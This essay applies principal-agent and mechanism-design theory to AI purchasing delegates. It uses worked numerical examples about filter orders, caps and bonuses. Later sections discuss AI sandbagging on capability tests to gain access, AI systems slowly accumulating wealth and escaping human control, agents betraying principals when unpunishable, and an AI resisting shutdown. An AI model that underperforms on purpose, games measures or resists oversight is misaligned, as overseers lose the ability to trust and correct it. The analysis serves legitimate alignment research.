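The vendor is not one of the delegate's principals, but its training also affects how the delegate reads an instruction like "keep both plants supplied". The manager can therefore know exactly what she asked for and still not know what the delegate took her to mean. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships between people and AI systems as "layered", because the vendor mediates and shapes them.

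If better measurement of results lets the principal reward the agent for profit, the agent searches harder and she has less reason to check, so the agent decides more cases. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler's observation that General Electric's head office paid little attention to its long-established businesses in the 1980s and ran them through budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where uncertainty made such incentives harder to design. A manufacturer with good monthly figures on prices and late deliveries might likewise check fewer individual orders.

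Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a manager overrules a delegate is an imperfect measure of the delegate's real authority, because agents hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. They also suggest finding out who gets courted in an organisation. By that test, if the manufacturer's suppliers stop courting the manager and start rewriting their catalogue pages to suit the delegate, the delegate has probably gained real authority.

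### Taking advice or handing over the decision

Instead of waiting for a proposal, the principal could ask the agent what it knows and then choose for herself. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that an adviser whose interests differ from hers will tell her only roughly what it knows. The following example uses quadratic preferences, a standard special case also used in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024).

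Suppose the manufacturer needs somewhere between 0 and 1,000 filters, with every number equally likely. The delegate knows the right number and the manager doesn't. Her loss is the square of the gap, in thousands of filters, between what she needs and what she orders. The delegate has a bias of 0.2, so its ideal order is 200 more filters than she needs, perhaps because it was trained to avoid running out.

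If she took the delegate's word, it would add 200 to every figure. If she then subtracted 200, it would add more, so she can't rely on any exact figure. But she can rely on a vaguer report of whether her need is below or above 100. She then orders the midpoint of the reported range, which is 50 for the lower range and 550 for the upper. If she needs exactly 100, the delegate wants her to order 300, which is equally far from 50 and 550. It prefers 50 for any lower need and 550 for any higher need, so it has no reason to lie.

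Her average loss from a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, and her need falls in that range with probability *L*. This gives

*loss with advice = (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 ≈ 0.061*

*loss with delegation = 0.2² = 0.04*

Without advice, she would order 500 every time and lose about 0.083. Advice reduces the loss, but she reduces it further by letting a delegate she knows to be biased place the order.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) credits the general result to the economist Wouter Dessein. In 2002 Dessein showed that full delegation beats asking for advice when the principal knows the agent's bias and the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. In the filter example, the limit is a bias of about 290 filters, beyond which the principal should ignore the delegate and order 500.

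She can also delegate within limits. If she caps orders at 800, the delegate can still use its information, but it can no longer order 1,200 filters when she needs 1,000. Her average loss falls to about 0.029. To set the cap, she needs to know only the general range of her needs and the size of the delegate's bias, not how many filters she needs this time. A principal with much less information than her agent can therefore gain from the right to set its limits.

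The case for handing over the decision rests on fairly demanding assumptions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that it can fail if the agent's bias depends on something only the agent knows, or if the principal has private information. The case also assumes that the adviser changes its reports to offset the principal's corrections. If an AI delegate always reported 200 too many, regardless of how the principal used the figure, she could subtract 200 and lose nothing.

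Real advisers may also be more truthful than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, a worker knew which of four situations applied and the manager did not. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite was worth 120 to her and 10 to the worker, the worker's favourite was worth 10 to her and 120 to the worker, and a compromise was worth 80 to each. The manager could ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, and she could exclude some projects first. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70 per cent, exclude the project the worker prefers when they disagree if the chance is between about 52 and 70 per cent, and leave the worker no choice below that.

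Workers almost always told the truth when their interests coincided with their managers' and distorted it mainly when the interests clashed. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. Those who delegated set tighter limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts, but managers' choice between asking for advice and delegating showed no clear relation to the degree of conflict. A manager whose interests seldom clash with her delegate's may therefore be able to keep more of the decisions by asking for advice than Crawford and Sobel's model suggests.

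### Authority in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model, mostly on students in Zurich. Each pair of principal and agent faced 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's and 33 paid nothing. A favourite card paid its owner 40 points and the other player 20 or 35, depending on the version of the game. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each player then chose a probability of learning where all the cards were, at a cost that rose from nothing to 25 points.

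Principals who kept control but learned nothing followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1 per cent of cases. Those who learned the payoffs always picked their own favourite. These results strongly support the model's account of approval, although approval was unusually safe in this game because both players knew that even the agent's favourite card paid the principal at least twice as much as the face-up card.

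Principals were much less willing to give up formal authority than the model predicts. In the two versions where delegating maximised a principal's expected earnings, they delegated only 35.5 and 42.7 per cent of the time, although those who delegated earned about 30 and 45 per cent more than those who kept control. They delegated 16.3 and 13.9 per cent of the time in the two versions where keeping control maximised expected earnings. Even with practice and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time over the last 25 rounds of a 50-round version.

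Fehr and colleagues concluded that people dislike being overruled. Principals chose to delegate 67.1 per cent of the time when an agent with authority could not overrule them, compared with 41.3 per cent in a similar game where it could. People may therefore keep a formal right even when it costs them money, and a firm may require a human signature on every order even if the signature isn't useful.

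Players without authority often gave up. Depending on the version, agents without authority chose to make no effort at all between 28.5 and 50.3 per cent of the time, although a 5 per cent chance of learning the payoffs would have reduced their earnings by only 0.06 points. Principals who kept control therefore held most of the real authority too. They learned the payoffs with an average probability of between 48 and 66 per cent, against 14 to 27 per cent for their agents. The experiment confirms that uninformed principals approve what they see, but its principals were far better informed than a manager who checks one order in ten.

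If people stop making an effort when they lack authority, a firm has to be careful about which decisions it gives to an AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a principal who can let either a human or an AI decide. In their model, the AI's choices are closer to what she wants, but she may need the human to learn about the options. When she needs this, she is more likely to let the human decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of relying on AI to people falling asleep at the wheel.

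This gives the manufacturer a reason to let a human buyer decide some orders that the delegate would handle better. A buyer who never decides anything has little reason to keep up with the market, and nobody could then tell the manager whether the delegate is buying well.

### How the right to decide affects what the agent proposes

Those who think power stays with the right to decide can reply that counting who settles each case leaves out the principal's influence on what is proposed to her. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, studied an expert who chooses how much to learn about the principal's interests and how much about his own. He researches only what matters to him if he makes the decision himself, but if she keeps it, he also researches what matters to her, because he needs her to believe his advice. By the same reasoning, a delegate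 that wanted its orders approved by a manager who worries about late deliveries would have to look into late deliveries. The manager might then approve every order and still have influenced which ones the delegate proposed.

She can also demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes only because the agent's preferred option is never worse for her than doing nothing. If that option might lose her money, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that it won't. For instance, the manager could refuse any long-term contract that comes without proof that the supplier is solvent. She must be able to verify the evidence, as she could with audited accounts, so the delegate's own estimate of the supplier's reliability would not count.

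An agent can also become less forthcoming when the principal holds the right to decide. Suppose the agent knows something early on that would make the principal's own research easier. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, which is worth a share β of what the agent's own favourite would be worth to it. If she learns nothing, the agent gets its favourite with probability *e*, its chance of learning the payoffs itself. It therefore gains from telling her only if β is greater than *e*. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of learning the payoffs would keep quiet unless her favourite were worth more than 90 per cent as much to it as its own. An agent with formal authority can share what it knows without fear that she will overrule it.

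It is unclear how much of this applies to AI delegates. A firm can instruct a delegate to disclose everything relevant, but a manager who doesn't know what it left out will struggle to enforce the instruction. Her influence over its proposals is more secure when she has a reasonable alternative to approving them. In the filter example, she can order 500 without any advice, so a report has to be credible to move her from that number. With the service contracts, refusing everything brings her nothing, so she approves whatever the delegate recommends, and it doesn't need to persuade her. For most of the 1,000 monthly orders, her alternative might be last month's supplier at last month's price, but only while somebody at the firm knows whether that supplier is still worth using.

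## The view that incentives keep a better-informed agent in line

A manager who can't judge her agent's proposals can still pay it for good results. If she designs the payment well, the agent has a reason to use its knowledge for her benefit, and she doesn't need to acquire that knowledge. On this view, knowing less than the agent costs her a limited amount of money, and the power remains essentially hers because the agent works towards results she chose.

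*Moral Hazard*, a survey by Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), discusses three drawbacks of paying for results: it exposes the agent to risk, it can leave the agent with a rent, and it can draw the agent away from other tasks. The case for this view depends on how serious these drawbacks become.

### Paying for results

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked how a principal should pay an agent whose actions she can't observe. She can tie his pay to the outcome, which depends partly on luck, but not to what he did. If he didn't mind risk, she could rent him the whole business for a fixed fee. He would keep every extra dollar he made, so he would work as hard as the work was worth. But most people mind risk, so a principal who ties their pay to results has to compensate them for bearing it, and she may settle for less effort than she would want if she could watch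 them.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a flat 1/4, and the machine would run for an average of 1 unit of time. Because she can't, the best contract pays him (*x*/2 + 1/4)², where *x* is the actual running time. He earns 1/16 if the machine fails at once and more than the flat wage if it runs for longer than 1/2. Even so, he works half as hard as he would if she could see him work, and the machine runs for an average of 1/2. Hidden action therefore reduces a measure of joint welfare, which gives his utility half the weight of the owner's profit, by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

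The owner can recover some of this loss if she learns more. If she can find out whether the part that failed was one the repairman looks after, she should pay him more when it wasn't. Holmström proved more generally that an extra signal can make both sides better off if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the outcome doesn't already provide. This is now called the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can help if it costs nothing to collect, because making pay depend on it very slightly adds almost no risk but still improves the agent's incentives.

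The manager could ask other suppliers whether they had received a request for order 212, the batch of bearings that the delegate bought after collecting one quote. She could also look up bearing prices for that week, which don't directly show what the delegate did but help her tell a good purchase from a lucky one. Holmström (2016) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that both kinds of signal are useful for judging an agent. He also gave an example of a fact that isn't useful. If good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take, an insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the locks.

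According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard this principle as the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard. But it has exceptions. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) studied an agent who must be paid both to produce a project and to announce honestly when it is ready. They found that whether a signal belonged in the agent's contract also depended on how severe the control problem was. An AI delegate that reports on its own work is in a similar position.

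No signal about the agent's action can help the principal more than seeing the action itself, which limits how much she can lose by not seeing it. For order 645, the expensive hydraulic seals, the manager can already see the action but doesn't know the delegate's reasons for it. Holmström briefly considered an agent who learns something about the task before acting. He found that informative signals are still almost always valuable, but that the principal does worse than she would if she could see everything.

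### How large the rent is

An agent who doesn't mind risk can still be expensive if he has no money to lose. Suppose the manufacturer hires a freelance buyer to find a supplier for a new part, with all figures in thousands of dollars. A thorough search costs him 6 in time and expenses and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The manufacturer can't see whether he searches, and it can't fine him if he fails. It can only pay a bonus for success, which must be large enough to make searching worthwhile:

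*0.8 × bonus − 6 ≥ 0.5 × bonus*

The bonus must therefore be at least 20. His expected pay is 0.8 × 20 = 16, and after the 6 that the search costs him, he keeps an agency rent of 10. He gets this much because he could make 10 on average without searching at all (0.5 × 20), and he won't search unless it leaves him at least as well off. In general,

*rent = chance of success without effort × cost of effort ÷ increase in the chance of success*

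which here is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 0.3 = 10. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, derive the formula for expected pay behind this calculation. The rent exists only because the buyer can't pay a fine. If he could, the manufacturer would pay him 10 for success and charge him 10 for failure. He would still gain 20 by succeeding, but his expected pay would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the rent would disappear.

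If the manufacturer could watch him perfectly, it would pay him 6 instead of 16, so perfect monitoring is worth at most 10, however valuable the part is. If success is worth 100, the manufacturer expects 80 − 16 = 64 with the bonus and 80 − 6 = 74 with perfect monitoring. If success is worth only 40, it does better to pay nothing and accept a success rate of one half. It then expects 20, compared with 26 under perfect monitoring, so monitoring is worth 6.

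Imperfect monitoring can remove most of the rent. Suppose a quick look at the buyer's records suggests a thorough search 90 per cent of the time when he made one and 30 per cent of the time when he didn't, whether or not he succeeded. The manufacturer can pay the bonus only if the buyer succeeds and the records look good. The buyer then has a 0.72 chance of getting the bonus if he searches and a 0.15 chance if he doesn't, so a bonus of about 10.5 is enough to make him search. His expected pay falls to 7.6 and his rent to 1.6, less than a fifth of what it was without the check.

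The guarantee weakens as the agent gets more choices. Balmaceda and colleagues compared the total welfare from the best effort with the welfare that results when the principal can't see effort and can't fine the agent. They proved that the first is at most n times the second, where n is the number of effort levels available. The parties can therefore lose up to half of the possible welfare with two levels, and up to nine-tenths with ten. They interpreted the number of levels as the agent's discretion. They also found that when a job consists of many independent tasks with two effort levels each, the factor stays at two regardless of the number of tasks. The guarantee is therefore much better for 1,000 separate orders, each of which the agent either researches or doesn't, than for one open-ended instruction to reorganise the supply chain.

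All of this assumes that the worst the agent can do is work too little. An idle buyer still succeeds half the time, and the manufacturer can always pay nothing and accept those odds. If one of the buyer's hidden choices could cost the manufacturer 1,000, a rent of 10 would be a poor measure of the manufacturer's risk.

### Paying for what can be measured

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discussed the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests covered. The paper showed that the opponents could be right. When tasks compete for an agent's attention, rewarding one draws effort away from the others, so the reward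 for an easily measured task should be weaker when the others are hard to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentives, even though the agent would respond strongly to them.

The agent may also find ways to raise the measure that do nothing for the principal. Suppose the manufacturer pays a buyer a share *s* of the discounts he obtains from list prices. He can bargain harder, which saves real money, or choose suppliers that inflate their list prices, which saves nothing. One unit of effort on either adds one unit to the measured discount, and each activity costs him half the square of the effort he puts into it. He then puts *s* into each. The firm gains *s* from the bargaining, and the two activities cost *s*²/2 each, so

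*joint gain = s − s²*

The gain is greatest, at 1/4, when his share is one half. If bargaining were all he could do, the best share would be 1 and the gain 1/2. When he can do both, a share of 1 reduces the gain to zero, because his efforts cost as much as the bargaining saves. Luck plays no part in this example and the firm measures the discount perfectly, but the discount is the wrong thing to measure.

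In practice, the losses can far exceed any bonus. The US bank Wells Fargo checked its branch managers' sales targets daily, and some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts made the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considered the damage to its reputation a much larger loss. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test whose results affected how the authorities treated schools and teachers.

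Holmström concluded that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives for their employees. Firms have other instruments, and Holmström and Milgrom argued that restrictions can substitute for rewards. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during working hours, because the commission gives him a reason to return to work. It has more reason to restrict an official on a fixed wage. The manufacturer's manager might stop scoring her delegate on discounts and give it a list of approved suppliers instead. But the list depends on her right to decide, so the more she has to rely on restrictions, the less of her power comes from incentives.

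### Whether abler agents take more

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the problem of measurement will become much worse as AI improves. He expects machines to become extremely good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, until people lose any real ability to influence where society is going. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that research on agency gives little reason to expect this.

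Hanson starts from the view that losses from agency problems probably grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If people get twice as much done through agents, they lose about twice as much to agency failures and pay about twice as much in rents, but they are still better off. Similarly, if every cost and value in the freelance buyer example were ten times larger, his rent would rise from 10 to 100 and remain the same share of the total. For Christiano to be right, rents and failures would have to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up far worse off than if they had never used AI.

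Hanson then listed factors that economists have found make agency problems worse, including hidden actions and information, noisy results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. He did not list intelligence. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely clever, but their models still typically predict modest rents. The formula for the buyer's rent already assumes that the buyer will find the most profitable response to any contract.

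Hanson also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run a kingdom. He suspected that abler ministers would, on average, leave the child better off. He accepted that relations between people and AI might have some special feature that changes this, as his critics maintain, but he thought it was up to them to make that case. He set aside the separate possibility that AI systems might earn income, save it and eventually own most of the world's capital. That could happen even if every one of them served its principal faithfully.

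Hanson's argument is strongest where the principal knows roughly what the agent is like. The manufacturer could set the right bonus because it knew that searching cost the buyer 6 and raised his chance of success by 0.3. A firm that installs an AI delegate may not know what the delegate is inclined to do or how much it can do.

### When aims and abilities are both unknown

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a designer who does not know the AI's preferences, which actions it can take, or what it knows about the world. Mechanism design is the part of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants will produce the result the designer wants. In this model, the designer commits in advance to rules that reward, permit or forbid actions depending on what the AI has revealed about itself, for example in a test or a trial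 period. The rules have to make the AI both honest and obedient, since it might pretend to be weak and then do something it had appeared unable to do.

The designer has one advantage, because an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. An AI that can negotiate in Japanese can deliberately fail a Japanese test, but one that can't has no way to pass. Passing therefore proves that an AI has at least that much ability, while failing proves very little. Researchers have observed this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, in AI models that were told a high score would lead to restrictions.

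How much a test helps depends on how the delegate's ability and bias are related. Bergemann and colleagues use the same kind of preferences as the earlier filter example, in which the manager capped the orders of a delegate that always wanted too many. In general, the best cap is the most filters the manager could need, 1,000, minus the delegate's bias, so a more biased delegate should have a lower cap.

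Now suppose the delegate is equally likely to be a weak model, which can't arrange orders above 900 filters, or a strong model, which can arrange any order. The manager can test which one it is before she sets the cap.

If the strong model is less biased, with a bias of 100 against the weak model's 400, the principal wants to cap the strong model at 900 and the weak one at 600. She can announce that any delegate passing the test gets the higher cap. Failing on purpose would only give the strong model less freedom, and the weak model can't pass. Her average loss is about 0.042, in the squared units of the earlier example, the same as if she knew everything about both models.

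If the biases are reversed, so that the strong model is the more biased one, the same test is useless. She would like to cap the weak model at 900 and the strong one at 600, but the strong model would then fail on purpose to get the cap of 900. To prevent this, she must give a model that passes at least as much freedom as one that fails. Her best option is to ignore the test and cap both models at about 708. Her average loss rises to about 0.047, still well below the 0.083 she would lose by ordering 500 filters every time, so even here her ignorance increases her loss only modestly.

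Bergemann and colleagues proved both results for a whole range of abilities. They also considered the case where models of middling ability are the most biased. The designer then has to give some models of different ability the same cap, but she can relax it for models that show that they are exceptionally able. These results matter in practice because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all make a model's release depend on its measured abilities. If a policy allows less access as scores go up, an AI that wants more access has a reason to score badly. The theory doesn't settle whether abler models are less biased, and a designer has to know this before she can tell whether her test is useful.

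### Knowing the bias and reducing it

A developer can spend money on making an AI less biased or on finding out how biased it is. To compare the two, Bergemann and colleagues considered AI systems that can all take any action and differ only in bias. No test of ability can separate them, and asking about their bias doesn't help either, because every one of them would claim whatever earned the loosest cap. Under a mild limit on how large the bias can be, one cap for all of them does at least as well as any menu of different permissions:

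*best cap = 1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias)*

For the filters, suppose the average bias is either 300 or 100. When it is uncertain, it is equally likely to be 100 filters above or below the average. When it is known, it equals the average. With the best cap in each case, the manager's average losses are:

| Average bias | Bias uncertain | Bias known |
|---|---|---|
| **300 filters** | 0.0549 | 0.0540 |
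| **100 filters** | 0.0154 | 0.0087 |

Removing the uncertainty saves her 0.0009 when the average bias is 300 and 0.0068, about seven times as much, when it is 100. Reducing the average bias from 300 to 100 also saves her more when she knows the bias. Each change makes the other more valuable because she sets a looser cap for a less biased delegate, about 900 instead of 700, and knowing the bias helps her more when the delegate has more freedom. With no cap, removing the uncertainty would save her 0.01 in either case.

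So a firm that puts all its effort into training and none into understanding the result, or the reverse, gets less than it could from either. When the average bias is above about 333 filters, though, a little uncertainty helps, because the cap already restrains the delegate if its bias is worse than average, and the delegate uses its freedom well if its bias is better. Here, a "known" bias means only that the training method reliably produces the average bias. Inspecting a particular delegate to find its bias, and then setting its cap to match, is different and can only help.

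### Rewards that cost nothing

The freelance buyer's bonus came out of the manufacturer's profits, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that an AI's reward can be a number in a training process, which a designer can make as large as she likes without paying anybody. A reward of 20 then costs her no more than a reward of 6, and she no longer pays the agency rent of 10. Her remaining losses come from what she can't measure. She could reward exactly the right action in every situation if she could observe both the AI's action and the true state of the world, but no reward, however large, would help if she could observe neither.

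A designer who can give AI systems large rewards without giving anything up can sometimes use them to make up for missing measurements. Suppose there are several AI systems, and what each believes about the others depends on what kind of system it is. The designer can ask each system to report its kind, then reward it according to how well the beliefs of that kind of system predict the others' reports. If the rewards are large enough, honesty becomes each system's best choice as long as the others are honest too, and she can get them to do anything they are able to do. But she has to know what each kind of system would believe about the others. The proof also shows only that honesty is one stable outcome, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

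In another arrangement, a weaker AI can tell how biased a stronger one is but can't do the task itself. If the weaker AI may choose any reward for the stronger one, it will steer the stronger one towards its own preferred action, and the designer gains nothing from its knowledge. The designer keeps control by restricting the weaker AI to a carefully built menu of rewards. She then gets the action she wants every time, even if she knows only an upper limit on the weaker AI's bias. The menu discourages the weaker AI from misreporting the stronger one's bias, because the wrong reward would tempt the stronger AI into extreme actions that the weaker one wants to avoid.

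These results hold only if an AI responds to rewards as if it had consistent preferences. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI's preferences may be whatever its training reinforced, or that the word may be shorthand for a stable pattern of choices, with no claim about the AI's inner workings. They also expect market competition to favour AI systems that choose consistently, since others can exploit one that doesn't. In their account, even sandbagging needs no deliberate plan, because if developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain will tend to be those that misbehave when nobody can detect it.

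The evidence that language models have consistent preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which models chose much as textbook economic agents would, and other work that questions whether their preferences are stable or can be steered. They warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. The models in Malenfant's game gave up points readily in one experiment and hardly ever in another, which is a further reason for caution about what a given reward will achieve. The theory also covers only a single round of testing and acting, and it assumes that the designer keeps to the rules she announced. In practice she might change them after seeing what the AI did, and an AI that expected this would behave differently from the start.

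A purchasing manager can set a cap or withdraw a permission, but she usually has no say in how her AI delegate was trained. The vendor controls the training rewards, which are free and unlimited. If incentives keep a better-informed delegate in line, the manufacturer she works for holds the delegate's power only as far as the vendor has trained it to care about what its deployer wants.

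## The view that agency theory does not fit highly capable AI

The models behind Hanson's argument put no limit on how clever the agent can be, but they assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do. The manufacturer knew that its freelance buyer could either search or not search, and what each choice was worth. Critics doubt that anyone could list the options and their values for an agent far more capable than its principal. They think the models understate how much such an agent could take, because the principal may never have thought of its most damaging options and nobody may be able to punish it afterwards.

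### Losing control without large rents

*What failure looks like*, the 2019 essay by Christiano that Hanson was answering, describes failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and the things they can't measure slowly suffer. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition favours firms that grow. These patterns could come to dominate what an AI system does and cause a sudden breakdown.

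Christiano later described the point of no return on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to take it back. Hart made a similar point about the coal mine, where the right to dismiss the manager was worth little if nobody else could do his job. In Christiano's version, people gradually lose the ability to use that right without deciding to give it up.

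Hanson took this to mean that AI systems would extract enormous agency rents. Christiano doesn't think the scenario requires them, because ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems could save them. Suppose people own wealth of 1,000, which grows by 2 per cent a year. AI systems start with nothing, gain rents of 1 a year and reinvest everything at 5 per cent. After *t* years:

*people's wealth = 1,000 × 1.02ᵗ*

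*AI systems' wealth = 20 × (1.05ᵗ − 1)*

With these invented figures, the two are equal after about 135 years. People are then 14 times as rich as at the start but own only half of everything, even though the yearly rents never exceeded a thousandth of their wealth.

Critics therefore object that rents are too narrow a measure. A rent is what the agent gains from the task, and it leaves out what the agent later does with the gain. If the freelance buyer saved his bonuses and used them to drive the manufacturer out of business, his rent would still be 10. But an AI system can accumulate rents only if it has somewhere to keep them. A delegate that the firm shuts down after every order can't save anything, and most of what it earns goes to its owner.

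### What the models leave out

Principal-agent models seldom include an agent who is cleverer than the principal. Critics who searched for examples and consulted specialists in contract theory found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists usually assume that both sides are perfectly rational and that the agent chooses from a short list of actions known to both.

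A cleverer agent could find an action that isn't on the list. Suppose the freelance buyer, whose bonus is 20, discovers a supplier of untested parts. Choosing it takes him no effort and succeeds 90 per cent of the time by the manufacturer's measure, but it later costs the manufacturer 500 in recalls. He expects to make 18 this way, which is 8 more than the 10 he expects from an honest search. The manufacturer's expected result falls by 492, from 64 to 90 − 18 − 500 = −428.

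A few economists have modeled a principal who overlooks such an option. But the bad result follows almost directly from that assumption, and the model can't show how likely real principals are to overlook anything. Defenders of agency theory reply that ordinary agency relationships are full of surprises too, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions. They ask critics to show that surprises from AI would differ in kind or scale. That request is reasonable, but models that leave out surprises can't show that the surprises will be small.

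The results are also brittle, in the sense that they depend heavily on details. The formula for the buyer's rent illustrates this. Searching costs him 6 and gives him a 0.8 chance of success, and the part is now worth 1,000, so the manufacturer always wants him to search:

| Chance of success without searching | Buyer's rent |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.9 |
| **0.5** | 10 |
| **0.7** | 42 |

A buyer who gets good results without effort needs a large bonus to make effort worthwhile. If greater ability improves only the results he gets without effort, his rent rises. If it makes searching easier, his rent falls. The theory therefore gives no general answer to whether more capable agents collect more rent, which counts against a confident prediction from either side. Hanson has replied that any theory's conclusions depend on its assumptions. That is true, but nobody has measured these effects of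 ability in AI delegates.

Imperfect monitoring may not even produce rents by itself. In the freelance buyer's case, competition for the job doesn't remove the rent, because a buyer who offered to work for too small a bonus wouldn't search. With a bonus of 15, he would make 0.8 × 15 − 6 = 6 by searching and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 by not searching. The rent survives because he has no money to pay a fine or buy the job in advance. Hidden action therefore produces a rent only when combined with something else, such as an agent that has nothing to lose or has private information about its own costs. AI delegates have nothing to lose, which favours rents. But vendors can copy them cheaply, so they can't charge for being scarce, and developers give up nothing when they hand out rewards in training.

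### Agents that nobody can punish

Most of the models assume that a court will enforce the contract. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, questions this assumption with Hanson's own example of a child monarch who needs able ministers. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi, regent of China, put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days.

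Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals restraining AI systems too. Armstrong doubted that people could count on this, but he thought the question needed separate investigation.

A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen only cases of failure. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, Armstrong would need to know whether ministers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, and he gave no figures. Armstrong answered that he chose the cases to illustrate a type of failure that economists rarely list, and a few examples are enough for that. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson was discussing averages, while Christiano's worry might come true if a single powerful AI went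 wrong. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one would is 63 per cent.

The objection about enforcement has limits. People direct AI systems mainly by training and instructing them, so the "contract" is largely the goal itself, and no court has to make a system pursue the goal it already has. The difficulty is then the goal's incompleteness, as with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's vase. But people may keep using AI systems they can't hold to an agreement, either because they don't find out in time or because their firm's competitors all use such systems and they feel they have no choice.

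### Why the legal remedies weaken

Courts and economists developed their ideas about agency around human beings. Their remedies include incentives set before the work starts, monitoring during it, and enforcement after it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asked what happens to these three remedies when the agent is opaque, fast and running in many places at once.

Companies can motivate executives by tying their pay to profits, but AI agents don't want money by default. A designer could make an AI agent care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent gets the company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar situation. This point may matter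 less as models improve. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the strongest models never accepted a losing contract.

Monitoring is already difficult when the principal hired the agent for expertise she lacks. Kolt expects it to cost more when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, act unpredictably and do jobs that are hard to judge, such as running an online shop. He quotes other legal scholars who find it circular to ask people to supervise systems meant to outperform people. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses, and people might rely on them too much.

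As for enforcement, a principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine or imprison him, and he can lose his reputation. Shutting down an AI agent may cause serious losses if important work depends on it. Fines and prison don't deter an AI agent by default. Designing it to value its freedom could make prison a deterrent, but would also give it a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt notes an argument that the companies producing AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations. A penalty that doesn't deter the AI agent could therefore still influence the company that produced it.

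The law also requires an agent to tell the principal any facts it knows that she would want to have. To apply this duty to order 645, the expensive hydraulic seals, someone would have to establish what the delegate "knew" about late deliveries, and Kolt describes that as an open scientific question. Kolt still uses agency theory to identify the problems of information, authority and loyalty, but he finds that the usual remedies don't carry over easily.

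### Slack without a conflict of interest

Even an agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can produce slack. Suppose the manager and the delegate both want the lowest total cost for order 645. The delegate's records suggest a 10 per cent chance that the cheaper supplier will deliver late, and it guesses that a stopped production line would cost $5,000. That makes the expected loss $500, so the delegate pays an extra $300 for the reliable supplier. But the manager knows that the line will be closed for maintenance that week, and she would have bought the cheaper seals. A bonus would not have helped, because the delegate was already trying to minimise the total cost. She could have corrected the $5,000 guess, but the invoice doesn't show that the delegate made one.

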